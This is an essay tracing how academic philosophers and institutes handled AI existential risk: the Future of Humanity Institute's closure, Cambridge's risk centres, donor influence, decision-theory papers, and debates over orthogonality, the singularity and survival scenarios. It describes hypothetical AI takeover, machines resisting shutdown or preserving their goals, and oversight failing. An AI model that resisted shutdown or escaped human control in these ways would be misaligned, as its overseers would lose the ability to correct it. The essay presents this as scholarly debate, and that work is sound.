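In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In the email he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it, though it may have made the institute harder to rescue.

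These accounts are partly compatible. A small faculty office may have been unable to manage an institute of around 40 staff that wanted everything done quickly, and the resulting delays could have felt like hostility. Lack of capacity is a weaker explanation for the ban on fundraising, because new donations could have paid for more administrators. The ban makes more sense if the faculty did not want to house a larger institute. Every former member Ough spoke to believed the restrictions were meant to hold back their work, but the faculty's chair declined to comment, so most of the detail comes from the institute's side. Ough's article also discloses that his magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy.

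It is harder to tell whether the philosophers objected to superintelligence as a subject. An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers had little regard for the institute. They may have thought its topics silly, thought the topics reasonable but the research poor, or resented the paperwork.

### Price and the fear of ridicule

Huw Price had a much more conventional position, as the Bertrand Russell professor of philosophy at Cambridge. He became interested in the dangers of AI when he met Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who founded Skype, by chance. Tallinn told him that, in pessimistic moments, he thought an accident involving AI was a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price said in a University of Cambridge announcement that he was intrigued that a man with such a practical background in software took the danger so seriously.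 He told the story again in January 2013 in a New York Times essay, "Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen", whose title refers to a taxi the two men had shared.

Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society, and in November 2012 the three proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of the centre's proposed topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight", using the good name of Cambridge and of the centre's supporters to make neglected dangers more respectable. Price was open about this aim at the time, saying that the founders wanted to push the concern forward "in the respectable scientific community" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to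 study technology's risk to humans*).

Price later called the problem a reputation trap. Researchers avoid a disreputable subject because they fear taking it seriously will damage their reputations. Those who already work on it cannot repair its reputation, or their own, by argument, because nobody respectable will listen to them. The subject then stays disreputable whether or not it has merit.

Price's main example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen at around room temperature. In 2011 a physicist friend joked about two reports from Italy, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light and that an engineer had built a cold-fusion reactor. Price thought the reactor was less unlikely, since faster-than-light neutrinos would contradict relativity and he knew of no proof that such a reactor was impossible. His friend had more faith in the neutrinos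 because respectable scientists had reported them. They bet a dinner on it. A badly connected optical cable turned out to have caused the neutrino result.

That outcome shows that respectable people can be wrong, but a bad reputation may also be deserved. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post criticizing Price's views on the blog Why Evolution Is True, identified him as the academic director of the Cambridge centre. Defending cold-fusion research was therefore a risky way to improve the reputation of the study of existential risk.

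Price argued more convincingly that if scientists neglect a warning about something that could kill everybody, they may never get the chance to admit their error. Scientists usually sort the good unconventional ideas from the bad ones eventually, and often it does not matter much if this takes decades. Colleagues ridiculed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren before the two won a Nobel prize for discovering that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and the delay presumably meant that some patients got worse treatment.

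This is a reason to investigate strange warnings, but not to believe them. Price and his colleagues made the same point in a grant application, noting that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. They wanted to find out which dangers needed attention and which could be ignored. A centre devoted only to superintelligence would have had an incentive to find the danger serious, because its staff would have lost their jobs if they had decided it was negligible. The Cambridge centre also studied pandemics, climate change and the loss of species, so it could in principle drop AI and continue its other research.

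The centre's early money came partly from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which in 2015 funded a project on extreme technological risk. Part of the project was about reputation in science. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where researchers on AI risk, nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion described how their colleagues had treated them.

In interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Price called his role "academic engineering", by which he meant building communities of researchers who could tackle such risks. His contribution was to make it easier for others to work on the subject without embarrassment. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at between 0 and 10 per cent, and gave the same range for synthetic biology, but added that he was relying mostly on people who knew more than he did.

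The centre is still open. A $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* programme helped it create a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. Sonja Amadae was director by 2026. The centre has been part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

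The Cambridge centre has also moved closer to ordinary university work. The duties in the university's 2026 job advertisement for an *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* include teaching, examining and helping with admissions for a master's degree. Paying students make a centre harder to close. But the post is for a fixed term, and the degree is in global risk, so a philosophy student at Cambridge could still graduate without encountering any of this work.

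### The Leverhulme Centre and the Global Priorities Institute

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence grew out of Price's first centre and opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects. Price was its academic director until 2021. He wanted the centre to consider how to make the best of AI as well as what might go wrong. He told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the designer of a self-driving car knows the goal is to get safely from A to B, but that nobody had yet decided what the goal was for AI in general.

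Some people asked Price how he could set up a centre for the future of intelligence when nobody knew what intelligence was. He answered that people should ask what intelligence does and look at what humans can do that gorillas and chimpanzees cannot. Chalmers had set aside similar objections by defining intelligence as behaviour. The centre now belongs to the same Cambridge institute as Price's first one, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists Rachel Adams as its executive director.

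Oxford's Global Priorities Institute was closer to mainstream academic philosophy. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed it from its founding in 2018, and the economist Eva Vivalt later took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed her. Its researchers studied how to do the most good, and much of their work was about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They wanted academics elsewhere to take up these questions, so they published in established journals such as *Noûs*, *Ethics* and *Philosophical Studies*. They also held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer programme for early-career researchers.

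Ough mentions the Global Priorities Institute as a comparable organisation that had survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, and calls it "less zany" than Bostrom's. Its survival seemed to show that Oxford's philosophers would tolerate unusual subjects if researchers wrote about them in the usual way. But it too closed, at the end of July 2025. Its closing notice contains no explanation, so the closure is weak evidence about the faculty's attitude, though it does show that publishing in the right journals was not enough to make an institute permanent.

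### The dispute over donors' influence

People who defended private donations could argue that the donors removed an existing distortion in what researchers studied. Bostrom's institute had studied human enhancement partly because the European Union funded the work, and systemic risk in insurance partly because Amlin did. Sandberg reproduces a complaint from inside the institute that too little money came from private philanthropists, so its researchers had to chase academic grants and do work they considered less important. Open Philanthropy's largely unrestricted money let them choose their own questions.

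One objection to donor funding is that it distorts the choice of research subjects more than department hiring does. When a department appoints a lecturer, referees and colleagues with different interests influence the result, and other departments may choose differently. A single foundation can pay for dozens of researchers because a few of its staff find a subject important. The donors may have been right about superintelligence when most philosophers were wrong, but the number of researchers they paid to study it is not evidence of that.

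Dependence on a few donors may also discourage criticism. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre published *Democratising Risk*, a paper arguing that studies of existential risk relied too much on one contested set of values, including longtermism and enthusiasm for technology. They said senior scholars had privately worried that criticising leading effective altruists would cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Even a groundless fear could discourage criticism, because researchers who avoid writing critical papers don't find out how donors would have reacted.

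The Global Priorities Institute provides some evidence on the other side. Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders, and Greaves and her colleague William MacAskill were leading effective altruists. Yet the institute employed David Thorstad, whose papers there included *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and another disputing that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The donors plainly did not require its philosophers to agree with them. Thorstad's example does less to answer the worry about which topics philosophers study, since even the institute's sceptics wrote about questions that effective altruists had made prominent.

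A donor can also affect how a university runs itself. Bostrom's institute asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. The institute's staff thought this was a reasonable request from a foundation whose money they could not spend, but they told Ough that it was poorly received. A faculty might reasonably object if its largest donor bypassed it and went to the vice-chancellor, even if the donor had a good case.

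The subject's funders also affected its reputation. Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later put the institute's reputation at risk. In the summer of 2022 some of its staff were travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to spend heavily on longtermist causes. Toby Ord, one of the institute's senior philosophers, was among the few who seemed reluctant to get involved. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed later that year, and the fraud at the companies damaged the reputations of effective altruism and the institute, although it had no bearing on whether Bostrom's arguments were sound.

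## 2016 to 2026: superintelligence in the philosophy journals

Yudkowsky had given journal papers a low priority, but by 2017 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, was presenting academic philosophers with its work on decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose. Philosophers had argued about decision theory for decades, so a referee could judge the work without having an opinion about superintelligence.

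### Functional decision theory

Most decision theorists are either causal or evidential. Causal decision theorists recommend the act that would cause the best results, while evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best evidence of good results. Suppose the police arrest a woman and her exact clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. On the causal theory, the woman should confess, because she cannot affect what her clone does and confessing shortens her own sentence either way. On the evidential theory, she should stay silent, because her silence is strong evidence that her clone will stay silent too.

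Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under this theory, an agent should treat its choice as the output of a procedure and ask what would happen if that procedure gave a different output everywhere someone runs or simulates it. The clone runs the same procedure as the woman, so on this theory she should stay silent. People rarely have exact clones, but anyone can copy a program, which may be one reason an institute concerned with AI took an interest in such cases.

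Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal and described the experience in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended major revisions, but the authors had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it.

Schwarz thought the functional theory was wrong. Suppose somebody can ruin you by revealing a secret, and wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. Schwarz thought you should obviously pay. A follower of the theory would refuse, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people seldom bothers with those who refuse. Schwarz replied that this is irrelevant once the blackmail has happened. But he admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also said his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, since published papers rarely convinced him either.

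He expected a paper to make a significant point, be clear, relate itself correctly to earlier work, and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one did only the first. For example, it did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. It also kept claiming that followers of the functional theory do better than everyone else, without a neutral way to measure this. They may face less blackmail over a lifetime, but someone already being blackmailed does better by paying.

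A deeper problem is that the theory asks an agent to suppose that its procedure gives a different output from the one it actually gives. A fixed procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so this is like supposing that two and two make five. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the clone confesses and that she stays silent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no account of how to reason from such a supposition.

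Schwarz denied that the editors had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. He pointed out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions. He was defending his own profession, but a second paper on the theory did better, which gives his view some support.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had written that paper with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2017) and said the two would present it at a philosophy workshop. The *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). In its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), MIRI reminded supporters that a vote had once ranked the journal second in the field for quality.

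The title comes from an old puzzle. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts perfectly and chose a city yesterday. Under the causal theory, the man has a reason to flee if he expects to stay, and a reason to stay if he expects to flee. On one leading version of the theory, a man who values his life at $1,000 ends up 50.05 per cent confident that he will stay, and he may do either. He dies either way, and fleeing also wastes a dollar. On the functional theory he stays and keeps his dollar, because Death will be waiting wherever his decision procedure sends him.

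A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also uses an example to argue against the evidential theory. A predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if either the house has no termites and the owner will respond by paying the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites, which would cost $1 million, and the owner will not pay. On the evidential theory, the owner should pay, because paying is a sign that the house is sound. But suppose that ten out of a thousand houses have termites, whether or not the owners would pay. If all the owners would pay on getting a letter, the 990 with sound houses get letters and pay $990,000 in total. If none would, the ten whose houses have termites get letters and nobody pays.

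The draft credits Gauthier and others with related ideas, but leaves the problem of impossible suppositions to future work. So the journal published the theory with its largest gap unfilled, which fits Schwarz's claim that the first paper failed mainly because of its presentation. Different referees may also have been more lenient.

Many decision theorists remained unpersuaded. In 2019 William MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that academics in the field did not take the theory seriously. He imagined a person who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to choose the right one. According to functional decision theory, the person should take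 the box with the bomb.

Defenders of the functional theory can answer that people who would take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it, and save $100 each time. MacAskill thought that somebody who can see exactly what each choice will bring should take the better one. As with blackmail, the two sides disagree over whether to judge a choice by its results now or by the results of being somebody who chooses that way. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) lists the functional theory among the existing alternatives, although Levinstein was not an independent judge of its standing.

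### One notion of intelligence or two

The papers on decision theory did not address whether superintelligence was likely or dangerous. Vincent Müller, who had surveyed experts with Bostrom, took up the danger in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021), published in the journal *Ratio*. The paper reduces the usual argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

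Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. An argument that relies on such a change in meaning does not establish its conclusion.

They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand might come to see that it was pointless, so a far more intelligent machine should be able to do the same.

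If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any person and threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. A dangerous program would have to consider more than that. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and which battles are worth fighting. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

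They acknowledged that they might be wrong and said the risk was still worth investigating. In a post called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Cannon asked readers of Yudkowsky's forum to look for errors.

Two months after the paper appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a person can, but argues that it need not accept the thought. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes them less likely to believe it. Similarly, a Go machine for which "bad" means only "leads to fewer wins" will consider the claim that killing everybody is bad, all else being equal, and reject it as false.

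Häggström also accepts Bostrom's argument that a paperclip maker would normally refuse to change its goal, but he describes an exception. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström notes that the example works under causal and evidential decision theory but apparently not under functional decision theory, whose followers resist blackmail. He therefore thinks that working out which theory is right may be crucial for predicting how a superintelligence would reason.

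Häggström admits that his answer is less secure if there are objective moral facts. A machine that discovered them might change its goals if moral knowledge motivates whoever has it, and philosophers are almost evenly divided on whether it does. But there is an existential risk if even one superintelligence might keep a bad goal, or might change it too late. Müller and Cannon themselves mention that some arguments present human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They say one should probably not call such an outcome a risk, but most people would want to know about it in advance.

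Their better point is that nobody has shown how a machine could be flexible enough to look beyond the board and still keep pursuing one fixed goal. Häggström's paperclip maker has a fixed goal because he stipulates it, which leaves open whether engineers are likely to build anything like it.

### Thorstad on whether growth would last

Müller and Cannon accepted that superintelligence was a realistic prospect. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, and gives five reasons for doubt. In the version he criticises, machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

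Thorstad first argues that proponents bear the burden of proof, because the growth they predict would be extraordinary. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Rapid growth often slows down. In a 1960 model, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but the actual population at the start of that year was about eight billion. The best reply is that superintelligence could arrive with much slower growth. By Thorstad's own figures, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is within the decades that Chalmers allowed.

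Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in America, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity by doing more research, roughly 14 per cent more for each doubling than for the one before.

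A defender can reply that more intelligent machines would also do more research. Suppose the first doubling of their ability takes a year, and each doubling doubles the research they do in a month. If every doubling needs 14 per cent more research than the last, growth speeds up. If every doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months, the third takes twenty-seven, and ten doublings take more than a century. So falling productivity does not rule out an explosion, but it does mean that somebody has to estimate these numbers. Thorstad notes that many of the models used to defend the hypothesis already include falling productivity.

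Bottlenecks could slow progress too. If machines can speed up only ninety days of a hundred-day process, it will still take at least ten days. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anybody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against an intelligence explosion in days or weeks, but a tenfold increase in the speed of research would still be enormous. Improving software also requires fewer new factories than improving chips.

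Physical limits raise a similar difficulty. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them. Growth must therefore slow eventually, but not necessarily near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre, so the laws of physics allow more intelligence per watt than present computers achieve.

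Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources computers use. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

Chess is an awkward example because its usual rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. In 2025 the research group METR published a possible candidate, the time human experts need for the software tasks that AI can complete. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This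 measure is closer than chess to the work of designing AI, though it does not measure general intelligence.

The second half of the paper is about Chalmers and Bostrom. Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example, Turing, from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

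In Bostrom's more detailed model, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. If effort rises with the machine's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. A machine that is twice as intelligent then applies twice the effort to a problem half as hard, and improves four times as fast. As evidence, he says that computers have doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

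Bostrom also expects machines to improve by reading more, for example the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad thinks this is plausible but unlikely to lead to an intelligence explosion, since people already have the Library of Congress and it has helped them only to a limited extent.

These objections seriously undermine Bostrom's fastest scenarios, and he relies on speed to argue that one project would outrun all its rivals and dominate the world. They are a weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive at all, since it could come through decades of ordinary progress.

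### A fellowship and a special issue

Thorstad's paper appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. One of the editors, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, had been a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the other, Dan Hendrycks, was its director. In 2023 the centre had paid a group of philosophers to spend seven months working on the risks of AI, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, which had also been the largest donor to Bostrom's institute. The other fellows included Simon Goldstein, Dmitri Gallow and Elliott Thornley.

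Gallow and Thornley both had papers in the special issue. Thornley proved three theorems about the difficulty of designing a capable agent that neither resists having its off switch pressed nor tries to get it pressed. Gallow tested Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. He assumed that a machine's desires were chosen at random and found that it would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep its options open. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. He concluded that the tendencies he did find at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

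The centre and its donors had a strong interest in the subject, so the special issue is not evidence that philosophers in general had come to think it important. But it published work on both sides, and it gave younger philosophers a well-known journal in which to publish on the topic and articles to cite, which Muehlhauser had once complained they lacked.

### Four ways to survive

In 2025, Goldstein published a broader paper, *AI Survival Stories*, with two senior philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. *AI Survival Stories* starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects people to survive must reject one of the premises, and the paper sets out four ways to do so.

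The paper's bibliography lists five articles about risks from advanced AI that philosophy journals published in 2021 or later, including those by Thorstad, Gallow, and Müller and Cannon. It lists only one earlier philosophy article on the subject, Chalmers's from 2010. These numbers give some idea of how the literature had grown, though one paper's bibliography doesn't cover everything in print.

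In two of the survival stories, the first premise is false. In one, the science is too hard and progress stops, which Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. Thorstad's arguments do little to support this story, because Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years, which leaves plenty of time for slow growth. They also doubt that the danger requires superintelligence, since millions of machines of roughly human ability, in charge of weapons and much of the economy, might be enough. Both papers cite the same research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Thorstad reads it as evidence against explosive growth, while Cappelen and colleagues read it as evidence that human-level AI is on its way, and both could be right.

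In the other story, people ban the research. The main obstacle is that AI developers are in a race, and any that stop still bear the risks their competitors create. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban. They imagine that safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody then sees a reason to ban anything, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that safety researchers should work to prevent accidents but also prepare to make political use of them.

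The other two stories reject the second premise. In one, the machines might have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, and indifference would be enough. But machines and people would still compete for resources, and if an indifferent machine left for outer space, the companies would build another that was more useful to them. In the other, people might reliably detect dangerous machines and switch them off. But even small risks add up over thousands of years. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be about 63 per cent.

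To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each story is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed. They then multiply the chances of failure. Someone who gives the four stories chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or a 21.6 per cent chance of destruction. These are some of their examples:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
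|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The preprint contains two slips. It puts the lowest risk at roughly 24 per cent for somebody who gives each story a probability between 5 and 25 per cent, but 0.75 to the fourth power is about 32 per cent. It also describes the strong optimist as 6,561 times more confident of survival than the pessimist, but that figure is the ratio of their estimates of destruction. Their estimates of survival, 99.99 and 34.4 per cent, differ by a factor of about three.

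The authors conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. This conclusion depends partly on how many survival stories there are. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth, for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, and gives it a 25 per cent chance, the risk falls from 6.25 to 4.7 per cent. The authors mention that there could be a fifth story but don't do this calculation. The lower figure is not negligible, but it is below their 5 per cent threshold.

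Thorstad had replied to arguments of this kind in his paper, published the year before. Without an intelligence explosion, he says, people would have more time to notice the danger and respond, and rival projects would have more time to catch up. It would also be harder for weaker machines to kill everyone, since even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the threat is distant, later generations may be richer and better informed, and so better able to deal with it.

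The last point matters because the calculation covers thousands of years. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over three thousand years is less than one in fifty thousand each year, which would hardly be urgent. Cappelen and colleagues think human-level AI will probably come soon, so they may expect much of the danger early, but their figure does not include the timing.

Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from Cappelen and colleagues. He wants strong evidence for an unusual kind of growth, while they want sceptics to explain how people will survive. Both demands are reasonable because they concern different claims. People can reasonably doubt an intelligence explosion until somebody provides evidence for it, but that doubt does not justify confidence that humanity will keep control of powerful machines for thousands of years.

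### The sceptics' popular arguments

Many objections to existential risk from AI first reached the public through newspapers and interviews, where nobody had to set out the premises. In 2026 Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of them in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Floridi and Dennett had made the first, the distraction argument, in 2015. The second, the argument from human frailty, is that the real danger lies in people's own failings. The third is that people would have many chances to intervene, or checkpoints, before an AI system could destroy them.

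The distraction argument has the same weaknesses it had in 2015. Its supporters have to show that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and even if they do, the danger could still be real.

The argument from human frailty resembles Searle's view that a computer program's malice belongs to its programmer. The argument may be right about who would be to blame. But Cappelen and colleagues already count terrorists' misuse of AI among the ways humanity might end, and a powerful machine would make a group that wanted to kill everyone far more dangerous.

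The argument from checkpoints directly counters the claim that the first superintelligence might leave no second chance, and is much stronger if Thorstad is right about growth. Governments would have more opportunities to act on a danger that develops over twenty years than on one that develops over a weekend. But they would still have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, while each worried that a competitor would carry on.

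## 2022 to 2026: how philosophers responded to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had asked it questions and received fluent answers. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. Searle and Block had both based arguments on imaginary machines that could hold a conversation, and philosophers now had a real one. At least one prominent sceptic about the singularity publicly took a new position.

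### Dennett and counterfeit people

Dennett's essay *The Problem with Counterfeit People* appeared in The Atlantic in May 2023. He wrote that anyone could now make artificial people who pass for real in many online settings. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and thought they could destroy economies and human freedom. He wanted laws against making them or passing them on, much like the laws on counterfeit money.

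Dennett argued that artificial people could undermine democracy by manipulating citizens' attention. Democracy depends on the informed consent of citizens. A company or government with a supply of convincing artificial people can use them to distract and confuse voters, and to play on the fears that voters find hardest to resist. Voters may then give up control of their own lives without being forced to. Dennett thought there might be a way to postpone this, and possibly to prevent it.

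Dennett's argument doesn't require superintelligence, because a counterfeit person has to be persuasive but could be bad at physics. To that extent he was continuing his 2015 essay, in which he feared that people would hand control to machines that understand almost nothing. His choice of opponents was newer. His philosophy had not been known for leading people to criticise big business, but Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, noted how scathing he was about companies such as Google and OpenAI, and about AI researchers, many of whom admired him.

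Dennett also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published the same month. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dennett had probably changed his mind, since in 2012 he had called thinking about the singularity an imprudent pastime, and in 2015 he had said that alarm about it distracted from a more immediate danger.

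It is less clear how much his view had changed, because the statement does not mention superintelligence. He may have had another danger in mind, such as counterfeit people wrecking the governments that keep nuclear weapons under control. He died in April 2024.

### Who signed

At least 25 of the signatories on the Center for AI Safety's list have job titles that mention philosophy. At least five more are well-known philosophers with other titles: Peter Singer, Huw Price, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Simon Goldstein. These thirty names are a tiny fraction of the profession, and the list is not a survey of philosophers' views. A philosopher's absence from it is very weak evidence of disagreement, since some were never asked and others dislike signing statements.

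Several of the signatures were predictable. Chalmers had argued since 2010 that people should take the subject seriously. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini held fellowships that year at the centre that published the statement. Ben Levinstein had written a paper with MIRI's director. Hilary Greaves had been the first director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund.

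Other signatures are more informative because they came from philosophers who had built their reputations on different subjects. Peter Railton is a moral philosopher at Michigan, and David Wallace is a philosopher of physics at Pittsburgh. Andy Clark of Sussex is known for arguing that people think with their bodies and surroundings as well as their brains. Dreyfus had used a related view to argue that AI would fail. Clark's signature suggests that philosophers who emphasize the body's role in thinking can still worry about machines without bodies.

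Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, who had taken Searle's side against Bringsjord in 2016, also signed. His two positions are consistent, because a machine can be dangerous regardless of what its output means.

The wording helped to attract such different people. Somebody who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign, and so could somebody who expects a paperclip-maximizing superintelligence. Because the sentence fits so many views, readers can infer less about a signer's beliefs.

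The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was much more specific. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of 22 October, according to the institute. It defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower standard than Bostrom's.

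The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists a retired admiral, two evangelical leaders, several Nobel laureates and Prince Harry, but no professor of philosophy. The announcement includes only a few of the names, and press officers choose people the public has heard of, so the omission is not evidence that philosophers refused to sign. Someone could also consistently sign the first statement and reject the second, by agreeing that the danger deserves priority but opposing a ban because it might be unenforceable or forgo large benefits.

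### Floridi and Vallor

Floridi kept most of his earlier view and gave it a new name. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that language models can act as agents without being intelligent, much as he had said of dishwashers in 2015. In his view, the models handle text with extraordinary success using statistics, but understand none of it.

By using the word "agency", however, Floridi concedes more than he did in 2015. Searle had argued that a machine without real desires could not set out to destroy anybody. Häggström replied, roughly, that a machine can act effectively towards a goal without having anything in mind, and this follows if a system can be an agent with no intelligence at all. Floridi can still doubt that such agents will become very powerful. His earlier reason was that machines succeed only where people have rearranged the world to suit them. Language models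 make this harder to maintain, because they work in the ordinary language that people were already using. He could answer that people had in effect rearranged the world for these models by putting most of their writing online.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor 2024), she argues that such rhetoric erases what matters most about being human. Calling a system superhuman because it completes more tasks implies that human intelligence is just the ability to complete tasks. People also care about what they do, hope for things, and feel responsible for one another. A system that does none of this is not a more advanced form of human intelligence, and people who call it superhuman may come to think less of themselves.

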